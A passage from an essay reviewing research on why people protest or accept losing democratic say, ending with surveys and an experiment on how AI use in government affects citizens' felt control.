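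People who have a grievance but little confidence in their influence seem to become resentful more often than they organise. Yousef (2012) analysed surveys from 40 developing countries and found that people who felt marginalised tended to hold more extreme resentment against the government, but were generally less likely to join movements for regime change. This shows that anger at being ignored doesn't reliably predict who will take part. It doesn't establish that felt powerlessness keeps people away, because they may also lack time, money or contacts.

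### Injustice, identity and collective efficacy

Gamson's hypothesis concerns a person's confidence in their own ability, but people protest in groups. An influential model in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) predicts collective action from perceived injustice, group identity and collective efficacy, the belief that the group can bring about change together. In this model, people who identify strongly with a group are readier to act for it, partly because they are more likely to see its treatment as unjust and to think it can win. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* describes a shared identity as helping relatively powerless individuals to see themselves as a group and act as one.

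The 2008 model rested on 182 estimates of how strongly identity, injustice and efficacy are each linked to collective action, and all three links were of medium size. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) pooled 1,235 estimates from 403 samples, with 123,707 participants, and added morality as a fourth motive. The average correlations with collective action were about 0.40 for identity, 0.37 for injustice, 0.37 for efficacy and 0.36 for morality. As the model predicts, identity seems to affect collective action largely through the other motives, since its coefficient fell from 0.42 to 0.14 once the analysis included injustice and efficacy.

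Most of these estimates concern what people say they would do or support. The supplement to the 2021 analysis, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates them from estimates based on behaviour, such as signing a petition or reporting past protests.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions or support | Correlation with behaviour | Share of estimates based on intentions or support |
|---|---|---|---|
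| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.35 | 88% |

Efficacy accounts for about 16% of the differences in what people say they would do, but only about 6% of the differences in what they do. A student who believes in the movement can say she is very likely to protest, then stay away because of rain or a shift at work. Morality is the only motive that correlates almost as strongly with what people do as with what they say they would do. This might mean that people who feel obliged to act are more likely to follow through, but the evidence is tentative because only ten estimates are based on behaviour.

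The figures are also raw correlations, and controlling for other factors could shrink them. In the pooled studies of individual efficacy and participation, the average for offline activities was less than half as large in models with controls. Only 7 of the 216 estimates for efficacy came from studies that allowed a causal interpretation. Their average was 0.40, close to that of the others, but with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.54.

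A limitation that matters more for the defence of rights is that 188 of the same 216 estimates came from places the coders classed as Western, a group that included Hong Kong, Russia and Turkey. Of those 188, 52 came from the United States. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) observes that psychologists have studied the causes of collective action almost exclusively in democratic societies, where activism is relatively safe. A belief that gets someone to sign a petition in Amsterdam may not be enough to make people act where protesters lose their jobs.

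### Having nothing to lose

Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, proposed that some people who think their group is powerless turn to more radical action. If collective efficacy encourages protest, these people would be expected to do nothing. An older study of the Watts riots in Los Angeles had found that people who felt powerless were more willing to use violence. Tausch and colleagues tested their proposal in three surveys, asking about actions that follow the rules of the political system, such as petitions and demonstrations, and actions that break them.

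The first survey covered 332 German students in 2008, during protests against tuition fees. For each extra point of belief that students could win, willingness to join peaceful actions rose by 0.36 points, with both measured on seven-point scales. Willingness to block buildings or roads rose by less, and that increase could have been due to chance. Willingness to use violence fell slightly as this belief rose. But so many of the answers about violence were "very unlikely" that a few students could have produced this result.

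The second survey, of Muslim students at an Indian university, found no statistically significant link between collective efficacy and sympathy for violence. In the third, of 466 British Muslims recruited through Facebook, people with lower political efficacy were less likely to intend to vote and somewhat more supportive of attacks on Western military forces in Muslim countries. Efficacy was unrelated to attitudes to attacks on civilians. One of this survey's three efficacy statements, about relying on the government "to do the right thing", measures trust, so the link may partly reflect distrust.

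The British survey also shows how feeling unheard can both weaken and strengthen the same person's willingness to protest. People with low efficacy were less willing to join peaceful protests, other things being equal. But they were also angrier about British foreign policy, and angrier people were more willing to join. This second influence, through anger, was a little over half as strong as the first (0.09 against 0.16), so researchers who ignored anger could easily conclude that efficacy hardly mattered.

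Psychologists call one explanation for radical action by powerless groups the "nothing to lose" strategy. Suppose peaceful protest has a 30% chance of saving a right, while a riot has a 5% chance and would end the chance of peaceful success by alienating supporters. Someone who believes these figures should reject the riot, but someone who thinks peaceful protest has no chance will see the riot as the only hope. The phrase refers to the cause, which rioters think is already lost, though they can still lose their freedom or their lives.

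Saab, Spears and colleagues, in *Predicting Aggressive Collective Action based on the Efficacy of Peaceful and Aggressive Actions*, argue that asking people generally whether their group can succeed combines two separate beliefs, one about peaceful action and one about aggression. They measured both beliefs among British students opposed to higher fees in 2010, and among Palestinians during the second Intifada, where the aggressive action was suicide bombing. People who thought aggression worked supported it more. Believing that peaceful action worked reduced support for aggression, but this effect was weaker the more people thought aggression worked. Some people therefore seem to choose aggression because they think it is effective, even when they think peaceful action is effective too.

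The results also supported the "nothing to lose" reading. Among people who doubted that aggression worked, those who also doubted that peaceful action worked supported aggression more than those who believed in peaceful action. This shows only that they were less opposed to aggression, not that they preferred it to peaceful protest.

People who already favour violence may also justify it by saying that nothing else works, a third explanation that fits both sets of surveys and that Tausch and colleagues acknowledge. In the pooled data, efficacy correlated positively even with actions that included violence. The average across 21 estimates was 0.31, not significantly lower than the 0.37 for non-violent action. Some of those measures combined violent and peaceful actions, which could hide a negative link with violence alone. Still, despair is at most one of several routes to radical action,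 and most people who feel powerless don't take it.

### How many others will march

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when somebody's confidence in the group changes just before a real protest, which surveys of intentions can't show. They ran the study in Hong Kong, where opponents of the Chinese Communist Party's influence marched every 1 July. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, which the government then withdrew. By 2016 much of the conflict was about an equal say. A committee of 1,200 people chose the head of government, and many residents wanted to elect their leader themselves.

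The experiment had three stages:

1. A week before the 2016 march, students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said whether they planned to go. They also estimated how many of the other participants planned to go and how many would go, and were paid for accuracy.
2. On the day before the march, about two-thirds of them, chosen at random, learned the true share who planned to go, which was 17%. Everybody then estimated again how many would go.
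3. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had been there.

In the first stage, 873 students guessed too low, thinking on average that about 8% planned to march. Learning the true figure raised their estimates of actual attendance. Another 361 guessed too high, thinking that about 36% planned to march, and learning the true figure lowered their estimates. If Cantoni and colleagues had compared only the average informed student with the average uninformed one, these opposite changes could have cancelled out and made the information appear to have no effect.

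Students who learned that more of the other students planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march themselves, while those who learned that fewer planned to became more likely. Many theories of protest assume instead that people are more likely to join when they expect more others to take part. Two common flaws in such experiments can't explain the result. Students might have taken a high figure as a sign that the cause was good, or as a hint about what the researchers wanted, but either would have had the opposite effect.

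Attendance was self-reported, which is a weakness because people often falsely claim to have voted. Cantoni and colleagues checked the students' honesty with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. The results suggested that students were willing to be truthful about sensitive political views.

Free-riding is one explanation for why a larger expected crowd would give someone less reason to join a march. A successful march benefits everyone who shares its aims, including those who stay at home, so a student who expects many others to march may leave it to them. Consistent with this, more public-spirited students were more likely to march than others with similar political views.

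Free-riding doesn't always make people less likely to attend when they expect a bigger crowd. Suppose the government will back down if 200,000 people march, so that one more marcher matters only if exactly 199,999 others come. A student who expects 150,000 has more reason to go when she hears that the crowd will be bigger, because a crowd of 200,000 now seems more likely, while a student who expects 250,000 has less reason to go. On average the participants expected about 155,000 marchers, far fewer than the half a million who marched in 2003. If they thought success required another march of that size, hearing that the crowd would be bigger should have made them more likely to go. Free-riding therefore explains the result only if they thought a much smaller march would be enough, or that each extra marcher adds less than the one before.

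A second explanation is fear of the police. Students thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. A student who stayed away would avoid the tear gas and still benefit if the march succeeded. But the risk to each marcher doesn't necessarily rise with the risk of a crackdown. If the police arrest 500 people in any crackdown, a 10% chance of a crackdown on 10,000 marchers gives each a 0.5% risk of arrest, and a 20% chance of one on 50,000 marchers gives each a 0.2% risk.

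Marching can also show other people what one believes, and joining a small march makes a stronger impression because it takes more commitment. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who marched after learning that attendance would be lower than they had thought had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did. The size of the university also supports this explanation. It had roughly 9,000 undergraduates, so raising expected attendance there from 6% to 17% would add only about 1,000 people to a march of tens of thousands. That is enough to change how unusual a marcher looks on campus, but too few to change the chance of success or of a crackdown by much, unless students took their classmates as a sign of what the rest of Hong Kong would do.

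Friends can still draw people in when large numbers put them off. In a follow-up study, *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. This raised their attendance at later protests, but only when enough people in their social network had also received the incentive. A student who would leave a march to 1,000 strangers may still go to avoid letting down the friends she went with last time.

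Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to hold mainly for protests in a long-running movement under a government that tolerates some dissent. If a single uprising will either remove a dictator or end in mass arrests, people may well wait until they are sure others will join. An attempt to cancel elections could resemble either case, depending on whether people still expect another chance to resist.

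### What a defender has to believe

The Hong Kong result complicates the claim that collective efficacy leads to action. Students who learned that more people planned to march probably became more confident in the movement, yet they marched less. Asking people whether their group can succeed doesn't show whether they think it would succeed without them. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts*, which examined intentions to resist under repression, therefore treats participative efficacy, the belief that one's own participation adds something to the group's effort, as a separate predictor. People can hold this belief without expecting to be decisive, which would be as unlikely in a march of 100,000 as in an election.

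Confidence in joint action, and in having some part to play, seems to matter more than external efficacy for defending an equal say. Gamson's dissidents don't trust the government but can still be the first to protest. For someone who has also stopped believing in the group, the remaining reasons to protest are anger, moral conviction or having nothing to lose.

Whether people defend their vote also depends on whether they think it is worth keeping. A railway worker with the highest possible collective efficacy might be certain that a general strike would stop the government from cancelling an election, but still not strike because she thinks elections decide nothing. She might strike anyway if losing the vote seemed unjust, since perceived injustice predicts collective action about as well as efficacy does.

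A study of actual defence would have to measure these beliefs before anyone threatened the right, because people who have just joined or avoided a protest may adjust their views to match what they did. Researchers rarely know in advance which right will be attacked, but they could add a few questions to existing panel surveys in many towns and wait for a government somewhere to postpone a local election or replace a council with appointed officials. The questions would ask whether residents acting together could stop such a move, whether the respondent's own help would add anything, and whether the council's elections make any difference to the town.

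Afterwards the researchers would need to interview people who did nothing as well as those who protested, and to check what people said they did against petition signatures or donation records where the law allowed. They would also need to record what each person gave up. A retired man who spends a Saturday at a legal march and a teacher who loses a month's pay in a strike have both protested, but only the teacher has shown that she would give up a lot to keep her vote.

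## Studies of why people accept the loss of a say

People who do nothing when somebody takes away their say can have different reasons. They may think the new arrangement is fair. They may have lost so often that they have stopped asking for anything, or had such bad experiences with officials that they avoid government altogether. Some may never have wanted much of a say. Others may dislike losing their say, but less than they dislike the other political party.

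Why people accept the loss of a say affects what they would do if resistance became easier. Suppose a court announces that it will restore a cancelled election if enough citizens object. People who had only given up hope might now sign an objection, while people who thought the cancellation was fair would not.

### Coming to see the system as fair

System justification is the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair and legitimate, even to one's own disadvantage. One explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to believe that they are unfairly badly off and can't do anything about it. A cleaner who can't change her pay, for example, may ease that discomfort by coming to see her pay as fair.

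Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) proposed in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* that feeling powerless makes people more likely to justify the system. Two of their five studies were correlational. In one, which used a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In the other, people who generally felt more powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate.

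The remaining three studies were experiments, one of which Krakovsky (2015) describes in an article for Stanford's business school. Some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerless, while others did an exercise that made them feel powerful. Everyone then read statistics about inequality, such as that American women earned 17% less than men, along with two explanations for each. In one, the system was to blame. The other justified the inequality, for example on the grounds that women had chosen to leave the workforce. Participants who had recalled being powerless were more likely to choose the justification.

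That comparison can't show whether feeling powerless made people more accepting or feeling powerful made them more critical. The last experiment is more informative because it had a baseline. In that experiment, experiencing powerlessness made people see government authorities as more legitimate.

Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019), in *A sense of power and system justification*, did not find the same pattern among Japanese students. In a survey of 91 students, those with a stronger sense of power justified the system slightly more, though the correlation of 0.083 could easily be due to chance. Another 53 students recalled either influencing somebody (the powerful group) or being influenced (the powerless group). On a six-point scale of system justification, the powerless group averaged 3.47 and the powerful group 3.42. An experiment this small could miss even a moderate effect, so it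 doesn't refute the original result, but it gives no reason to think the effect is large.

The kind of powerlessness in these studies may also matter. The Japanese questionnaire asked about influence over friends, family and colleagues, and someone remembering being bullied by a boss isn't necessarily thinking about whether parliament listens to her. Everyday powerlessness may still shape political views over time. Hedrih (2024), in *Powerless women more likely to endorse benevolent sexism and gender inequalities*, reports on a New Zealand panel in which women whose sense of powerlessness rose tended later to agree more with benevolent sexism, which presents women as needing men's protection.

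### Large tests of the theory

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested whether poor people and minorities approve of the system more than others do, as they might if feeling powerless makes people justify it. In American and international surveys with 151,794 respondents, disadvantaged people on average saw the system as less legitimate than advantaged people did, or there was practically no difference.

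Van der Toorn and colleagues could accept this result, because being disadvantaged is different from feeling powerless. A badly paid miner with a strong union may feel more powerful than a well-paid clerk whose manager can dismiss her tomorrow. Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg (2021), in *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect*, therefore looked separately at people's incomes and at where they placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Almost 50,000 people in 28 countries said how much government ministers and company heads should earn, and how much unskilled workers and shop assistants should. The ratio between the two shows how much inequality a respondent thinks is fair.

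Other things being equal, people at the top of the ladder favoured a ratio about 31% higher than people at the bottom did, which self-interest would predict. In more unequal countries, people low on the ladder were somewhat more accepting of high pay for ministers, as the theory predicts, but not of high pay for company heads. This partial support is indirect, since a low position on the ladder is only a rough sign of feeling powerless.

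Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, including van der Toorn, used a similar ladder with 12,788 people in 30 countries in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020). People on the top rung rated the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did, by about 15% of the scale. The estimated difference ran in this direction in every country. Most of the samples were university students, but about a third of respondents placed themselves in the lower half of the ladder.

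In the same survey, people who thought differences in power and status between groups were hard to change judged the system more harshly, even if they had low status themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people come to accept what they can't change. The low-status people who tended to see the system as legitimate were those who believed in social mobility. That fits a rival account in Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, which explains disadvantaged people's support for the system without a special motive to justify it. For example, members of a poor minority may support the system because they expect their group to rise within it.

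The experiments suggest that a passing feeling of powerlessness can make people more accepting, while the large surveys show that people near the bottom mostly don't approve of the system that put them there. I would give the surveys more weight because people who lose the vote live with the loss for years, far longer than an experiment lasts.

System justification also may not lead people to give up their vote, because in a democracy the vote is part of the system. Buchel and colleagues list threats to the system among the things that strengthen the urge to justify it. Someone with that urge should therefore oppose a plan to cancel elections, but after several years without elections, the same urge would lead her to defend government without them. The theory is better at explaining why people would get used to a loss than why they would allow it, and a government that acted quickly would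 benefit most from this tendency.

People can also support a system's ideals without approving of how it works. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that low-status Americans were more likely than high-status ones to notice that the system falls short of its goals. Someone who says they believe in American democracy may mean that they want their equal say to be real.

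### Learning from defeat

In the late 1960s, John Gaventa began visiting a coal-mining valley that crosses parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), he asked why people there did so little to challenge the stark inequality they lived with. Many political scientists at the time studied power by looking at who won open disputes. If nobody complained, they had nothing to study and might conclude that people were content.

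Gaventa drew instead on the political theorists Peter Bachrach and Steven Lukes, who argued that power can also work without open conflict. A mining company that beats a tax proposal in a council vote has used power openly. If councillors never put such a proposal on the agenda because they know the company would fight it, the company has used power without doing anything. And if residents come to believe that nobody like them could tax a company, they may not think of asking. Each defeat makes the next challenge less likely, until nobody challenges the company at all.

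A problem for this account is that silence looks the same whether people have suppressed their demands or have none. Gaventa therefore studied the valley's history. His book runs from the arrival of industry through the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933 to voting and "non-issues" in local politics. If people made demands before a defeat and fell silent after it, the defeat explains their silence better than contentment does. That explanation is stronger still if demands return when the company or the local bosses lose power.

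Critics objected that a researcher who looks for suppressed demands can find them anywhere. The people of any valley have never asked for most of the things they could have, and the researcher has to decide which of these they would have wanted. Residents of two neighbouring valleys might both fail to campaign for higher taxes on mining land, in one because they fear for their jobs and in the other because they think the taxes would close the mine. A valley's history can rule out some explanations, but a union defeat in 1933 can't by itself explain why somebody born in 1940 doesn't make a demand.

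I think a more convincing objection is that people may stay quiet out of fear. The anthropologist James Scott argued that people under domination often keep their resentment but hide it from those who could punish them. Someone who says nothing about the company because it owns her house has not necessarily learned to feel powerless, and may understand her position perfectly well. Robb Willer, one of van der Toorn's co-authors, makes a similar point about the experiments. According to Krakovsky, he thinks people deciding whether to challenge their superiors probably think first about what they could lose.

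People's behaviour once the danger passed would show whether they had been afraid or resigned. A frightened tenant might join a campaign as soon as she had a secure lease, while a resigned one would need some reason to believe that campaigns work. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2019), Gaventa gives some support to the view that the valley's people had not given up, arguing that commentators on rural support for Donald Trump overlook widespread resistance in the region, past and present.

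*Power and Just Transitions*, by Gaventa and Schwartzman, examines how the decline of coal affected power and resistance in the valley. If residents stayed quiet after a mining company left, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was old habits or lost bargaining power. They would have less to fear from the company, but the jobs would be gone too, and a strike only hurts an employer who needs the workers.

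### Learning to keep away

For many people, contact with government mostly means police officers, courts or benefit offices. Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman, in *Political Consequences of the Carceral State* (2010), linked contact with the American criminal justice system to lower turnout. They argued that people learn what government is like from the officials they deal with. A man whose main experience of the state is officers who search him and don't answer his questions may reasonably conclude that attracting its attention is a bad idea. He may then avoid voting, writing to a councillor or going to public meetings, because they all mean dealing with the state.

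This differs from losing a political fight, because he may never have made a political demand. It is also a more specific belief than thinking officials don't care, since he may think they care far too much about where he is and what he is doing.

Later studies have questioned whether the contact itself lowers turnout. People who get arrested are often young and poor and move house frequently, and such people vote less anyway. Suppose 30% of a group of men vote before any of them has been arrested, compared with 50% of other men the same age. After their arrests, 27% vote, while turnout among the others stays at 50%. A survey taken then would find a gap of 23 percentage points, but only 3 of those points would have appeared since the arrests. Researchers can estimate the effect more accurately by following the same people over time, or by comparing defendants whom a court has randomly assigned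 to harsher and more lenient judges.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from what people learn about government. Some states bar people with convictions from voting, and others restore the right without people finding out. People sent to prison also lose jobs, homes and friends who might have taken them to the polls. In the Virginia experiment, Shineman found that information about regaining the vote raised both political efficacy and trust. If bad treatment does teach people to withdraw, treating them as citizens again can apparently undo some of that.

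Avoiding government is also weak evidence of whether a person values an equal say. A man who doesn't vote because he doesn't want his address on a list might still be angry if the state took away his right to vote. But he would find it especially hard to defend that right, because he would have to protest in front of the officers he is trying to avoid.

### Not wanting much say

Some people may accept the loss of a say without suppressing any wish for one. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans have little wish to take part in political decisions. They dislike the arguing and bargaining, think most reasonable people agree on what the country needs, and would happily leave decisions to competent people who have nothing to gain personally. But the thought of politicians getting rich or serving special interests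 at their expense bothers them. They want democracy to be available when they need it but otherwise out of sight, hence "stealth".

An owner in the cooperative building might be glad if a management firm took over from the quarrelling board, as long as the lift worked and nobody took bribes from the plumber. If she found out that somebody had, she would want a vote to remove the firm. Her equal say is a kind of insurance, which people can value without wanting to use. They may also let it lapse when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

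Hibbing and Theiss-Morse measured these attitudes partly by asking whether politicians should stop talking and take action, and whether government would run better if successful business people or independent experts made the decisions. People may agree because they want less involvement in politics, or because they have a low opinion of current politicians. Those in the second group would prefer experts to the current parliament but might prefer a citizens' assembly to either.

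Later evidence suggests that many dissatisfied citizens do want more involvement. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, argued that people put off by ordinary party politics were among those most interested in other ways of taking part, such as discussing policy with their member of Congress. On this view, people avoid politics because they think it is rigged or pointless, which is much closer to low external efficacy than to indifference. But telling a survey that you want more involvement takes little effort, and someone who likes the idea of a citizens' assembly may feel differently once it takes up several evenings.

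Both views may be right about different people, who might vote differently in a referendum on abolishing their local council. Those who want efficient government without politics might vote for abolition if the officials replacing the council seemed honest, but those who want a different kind of politics would have little reason to, because they would lose a bad way of being heard without gaining a better one.

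### Support for strong leaders

Feeling unheard could make people willing to give up their say for a leader who gets things done. International surveys often ask whether it would be good to have a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections. Someone who thinks parliament ignores them may see little to lose, and may even expect to gain if the leader promises to speak for people like them.

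Low external efficacy could equally make someone wary of such a leader. Officials who ignore her while they need her vote are unlikely to pay more attention once they no longer need it. The conclusion people draw probably depends on who is in power. People who feel ignored in a democracy can blame parliament and hope for a strongman, but those already living under one can blame him. Pooling answers from both kinds of country could therefore hide a link that exists in each.

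In the American voting studies described earlier, the link between cynicism and support for Trump didn't last beyond 2016. Voting for Trump is also a poor measure of wanting a leader without checks, since many people vote for a candidate because of taxes or immigration. A strong leader's supporters may also start to feel heard once he wins, so a survey taken afterwards could find that people with high external efficacy like strong leaders, even if his supporters first backed him because they felt ignored.

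### When the other party is worse

Partisanship may explain more than any of these accounts does. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether American voters punish candidates of their own party for undemocratic positions. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented candidates whose party and policies varied at random. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as ignoring court rulings. Graham and Svolik argued that few voters put democratic principles ahead of their party or the policies they want.

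A voter can dislike a violation and still accept it. Suppose a voter rates her party's policies 10 points better than the other party's, and her candidate wants to close polling stations in districts that support his opponents. She thinks this is wrong and rates him 6 points lower for it, but she still prefers him by 4 points. If the parties were closer and she preferred her own side's policies by only 4 points, the same objection would make her switch. On this account, voters tolerate more violations as a country polarises, even if they care about democracy as much as before.

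This voter doesn't feel powerless. She is using her vote to get what she wants, and raising her political efficacy might make her even keener to help her candidate win. She also can't excuse her choice by doubting that a single vote matters. If she thinks one vote never decides an election, she could vote against the undemocratic candidate without risking the policies she likes. Since she doesn't, she seems to care more about voting for her own side than about registering an objection.

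The experiment has limits as evidence about defending an equal say. Choosing between invented candidates takes a few seconds, and participants may not have seen every violation as undemocratic. People often believe that the other side has already broken the rules, so ignoring a hostile court can look like self-defence. More importantly, closing polling stations in opposition districts takes away other people's say. Graham and Svolik's result helps to explain why people don't defend their opponents' rights, but it is less clear that they would accept the loss of their own as readily.

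People might accept the loss of a say if their own party took it away. When a government cancels an election, its supporters lose their vote along with everyone else, but they keep the government they would have voted for. The loss does them no harm until the government does something they hate, and by then they can't vote against it.

If partisanship is the main reason people don't protest against such a cancellation, the government's supporters should stay at home whether or not they think protest can work, while its opponents protest. If powerlessness is the main reason, people in both camps who doubt that protest can work should stay at home. The opposition's supporters are the most useful group to study, because they have lost an election they might have won and have no loyalty to the government that cancelled it.

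## Surveys and experiments on AI and the feeling of control

Most Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* draws on a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In the survey, 57% said they had not too much or no control, 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. About 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, and only 17% were comfortable with what they had.

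Having control over AI in one's own life is different from having political influence over it. A farmer who pays in cash and has never used a chatbot can largely keep AI out of his day, but he has almost no influence over which AI systems his government allows companies to build. A member of a parliamentary committee on technology has far more influence over the law, but she can't stop her bank from using AI to assess her mortgage application. Pew's question would make the farmer look more powerful than the politician. The 57% figure therefore doesn't measure political efficacy, although people who feel they have no control over AI in their own lives may well feel the same about AI policy.

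### Control at the doctor's and in Washington

Pew Research Center asked a similar question about medicine for *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). It asked about people's say over whether "a doctor or other healthcare provider uses AI in their healthcare", as worded in Pew's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*. In June 2026, Pew found that 53% thought they had not too much or no say, 33% thought they had at least some, and 63% wanted more say.

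Many of the people who reported having little say were probably right. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that 46% of the 3,488 respondents were unsure whether AI had played a part in their care. A patient who doesn't know that software read her X-ray can't object to it, even if the hospital would have respected her objection. In the same survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that providers disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would let some patients ask for a second opinion or go elsewhere, though it would not give them a veto.

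Expectations may also affect the answers. Pew Research Center found that 60% of white adults said they had little or no say, compared with 43% of Black adults, 42% of Asian adults and 40% of Hispanic adults. It seems unlikely that doctors consult white patients less, but people who are used to being consulted may notice more when nobody asks them. The Amsterdam researchers of the 1960s similarly suggested that people judge their own political influence against a norm of how much they ought to have. The survey can't test whether expectations explain the gap, and the groups may also differ in how much they know about AI in hospitals.

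People can want more control over AI without being confused about it or hostile to it. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that AI experts, like the public, largely want more control over the use of AI in their lives. Experts presumably understand the technology, so low internal efficacy is a poor explanation for their answers. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans think AI will hurt society. If 61% want more control, at least a fifth of adults must want it without expecting that harm, assuming that opinion changed little in the eight months between the two surveys.

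That 40% comes from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). On more political questions, The Next Web reports that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to handle it responsibly. These answers concern trust more than efficacy.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The most likely explanation is that a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. If so, many respondents were judging the people in office rather than the system of government.

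To measure political efficacy over AI, researchers could adapt one of the Michigan statements from 1952 to read "People like me don't have any say in how the government regulates AI". They would also need to ask about collective efficacy, such as whether voters could make the government slow the spread of AI if most of them wanted to, and to ask the same people about another subject, such as taxes or schools. External efficacy in the United States was already very low, so people who feel powerless over AI may feel just as powerless over everything else the government does.

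### AI in the tax office, the welfare office and the courts

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used a British experiment to test whether hearing that a government uses AI makes people feel less in control. They started from principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. A landlord who hires a letting agent, for example, may not know whether the agent chose the best tenant. In their account, citizens are the ultimate principal when a government gives work to an AI system, and they face three risks. The government may become unable to do without the system (dependency), people may be unable to challenge its decisions (contestability), and nobody may understand how it reaches them (assessability).

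The experiment had 1,201 participants from an online panel, whom the researchers selected to resemble the British population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read three short texts, one about processing tax returns, one about approving welfare benefits and one about deciding which defendants get bail. The texts told them to imagine that their country's system worked in the way described. For each subject, a participant saw one of five versions at random. For tax, they ran as follows:

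- In the human version, officials check returns by hand, which is slow and leads to some mistakes.
- In the benefits version, AI checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and costs fall.
- The dependency version adds that the tax office has dismissed so many auditors that nobody could find the cause when the system made errors.
- The contestability version adds that the remaining officials approve most AI decisions without reading them, and that AI also handles the first review of any objection.
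- The assessability version adds that the manufacturer keeps the system's criteria secret and the system gives no reasons.

After each text, participants rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were about trusting the government, and two measured loss of control: "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table shows the averages across tax, welfare and bail.

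| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in the government rose by half a point, but their feeling of having lost control also rose, by 0.36 points. This is a move towards what Paige's fourfold classification terms the subordinate attitude, in which people trust the government but feel unable to affect it. Although average trust stayed below the midpoint of 4, the result suggests that a government could win approval by running services with AI while its citizens came to feel they had less control over it.

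Participants felt less in control with the AI even though the human versions weren't especially flattering. The bail text, for example, described judges whose biases and tiredness led to unequal treatment, while the AI version described consistent decisions. Wuttke and colleagues call the effect robust across all three subjects, which slightly overstates it, because the increase in felt loss of control for welfare alone was 0.23 points, just short of statistical significance.

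Good news about AI may have had this effect because readers worked out some of the risks for themselves. In a pre-test with 301 other participants, people who read the benefits version agreed more than readers of the human version that the government could no longer function without AI, by 0.81 points, although the benefits version doesn't mention dependency. They also agreed more that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions, by 0.36 points.

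The versions that spelled out a risk had a much bigger effect. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint for loss of control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% in the dependency version. Wuttke and colleagues also give 45.4% as the share who wanted more AI after reading the human version, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The averages in the table don't depend on this figure. Trust also fell, though for welfare the declines in the dependency and contestability versions could have been due to chance.

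The three risks had nearly identical effects, and the pre-test suggests that participants didn't distinguish between them. Reading about secret criteria took 0.80 points off people's confidence that they could challenge an unfair decision, almost as much as reading about the difficulty of appeals did (0.90). This is reasonable, since it is hard to appeal against a decision without knowing the grounds for it. But it means a government can't learn from the experiment which of the three problems to fix first.

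The experiment also can't show how much of the effect comes from AI. The risk versions describe a tax office that has lost its experts, ignores objections and hides its rules, and most people would resent that in an office staffed only by people. No version described similar failures without AI, such as overworked officials rubber-stamping each other's decisions or a private contractor keeping its criteria secret. Without that comparison, the safest reading is that people feel a loss of control when government becomes unaccountable, and that AI is one way this can happen. The small effect of the benefits version is better evidence about AI itself, because that text describes no failure.

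The wording might have added to the effect, but probably not by much. The contestability text about tax said that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and participants then had to say whether "anonymous forces" make decisions about their lives, so some may simply have recognised the word. If this had mattered much, the contestability version should have had a larger effect for tax than the other two risk versions, but its effect was slightly smaller.

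A more serious ambiguity is which country the participants had in mind. They had just imagined a country with an unaccountable tax office, and the statements then began with "In this country". A participant could feel in control of British politics and still agree that people in the imagined Britain were losing control. The figures of about 5.4 may therefore show how participants would expect to feel if their government worked like that. They don't establish that two minutes of reading left four-fifths of the participants feeling powerless.

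### A belief about everyone's vote

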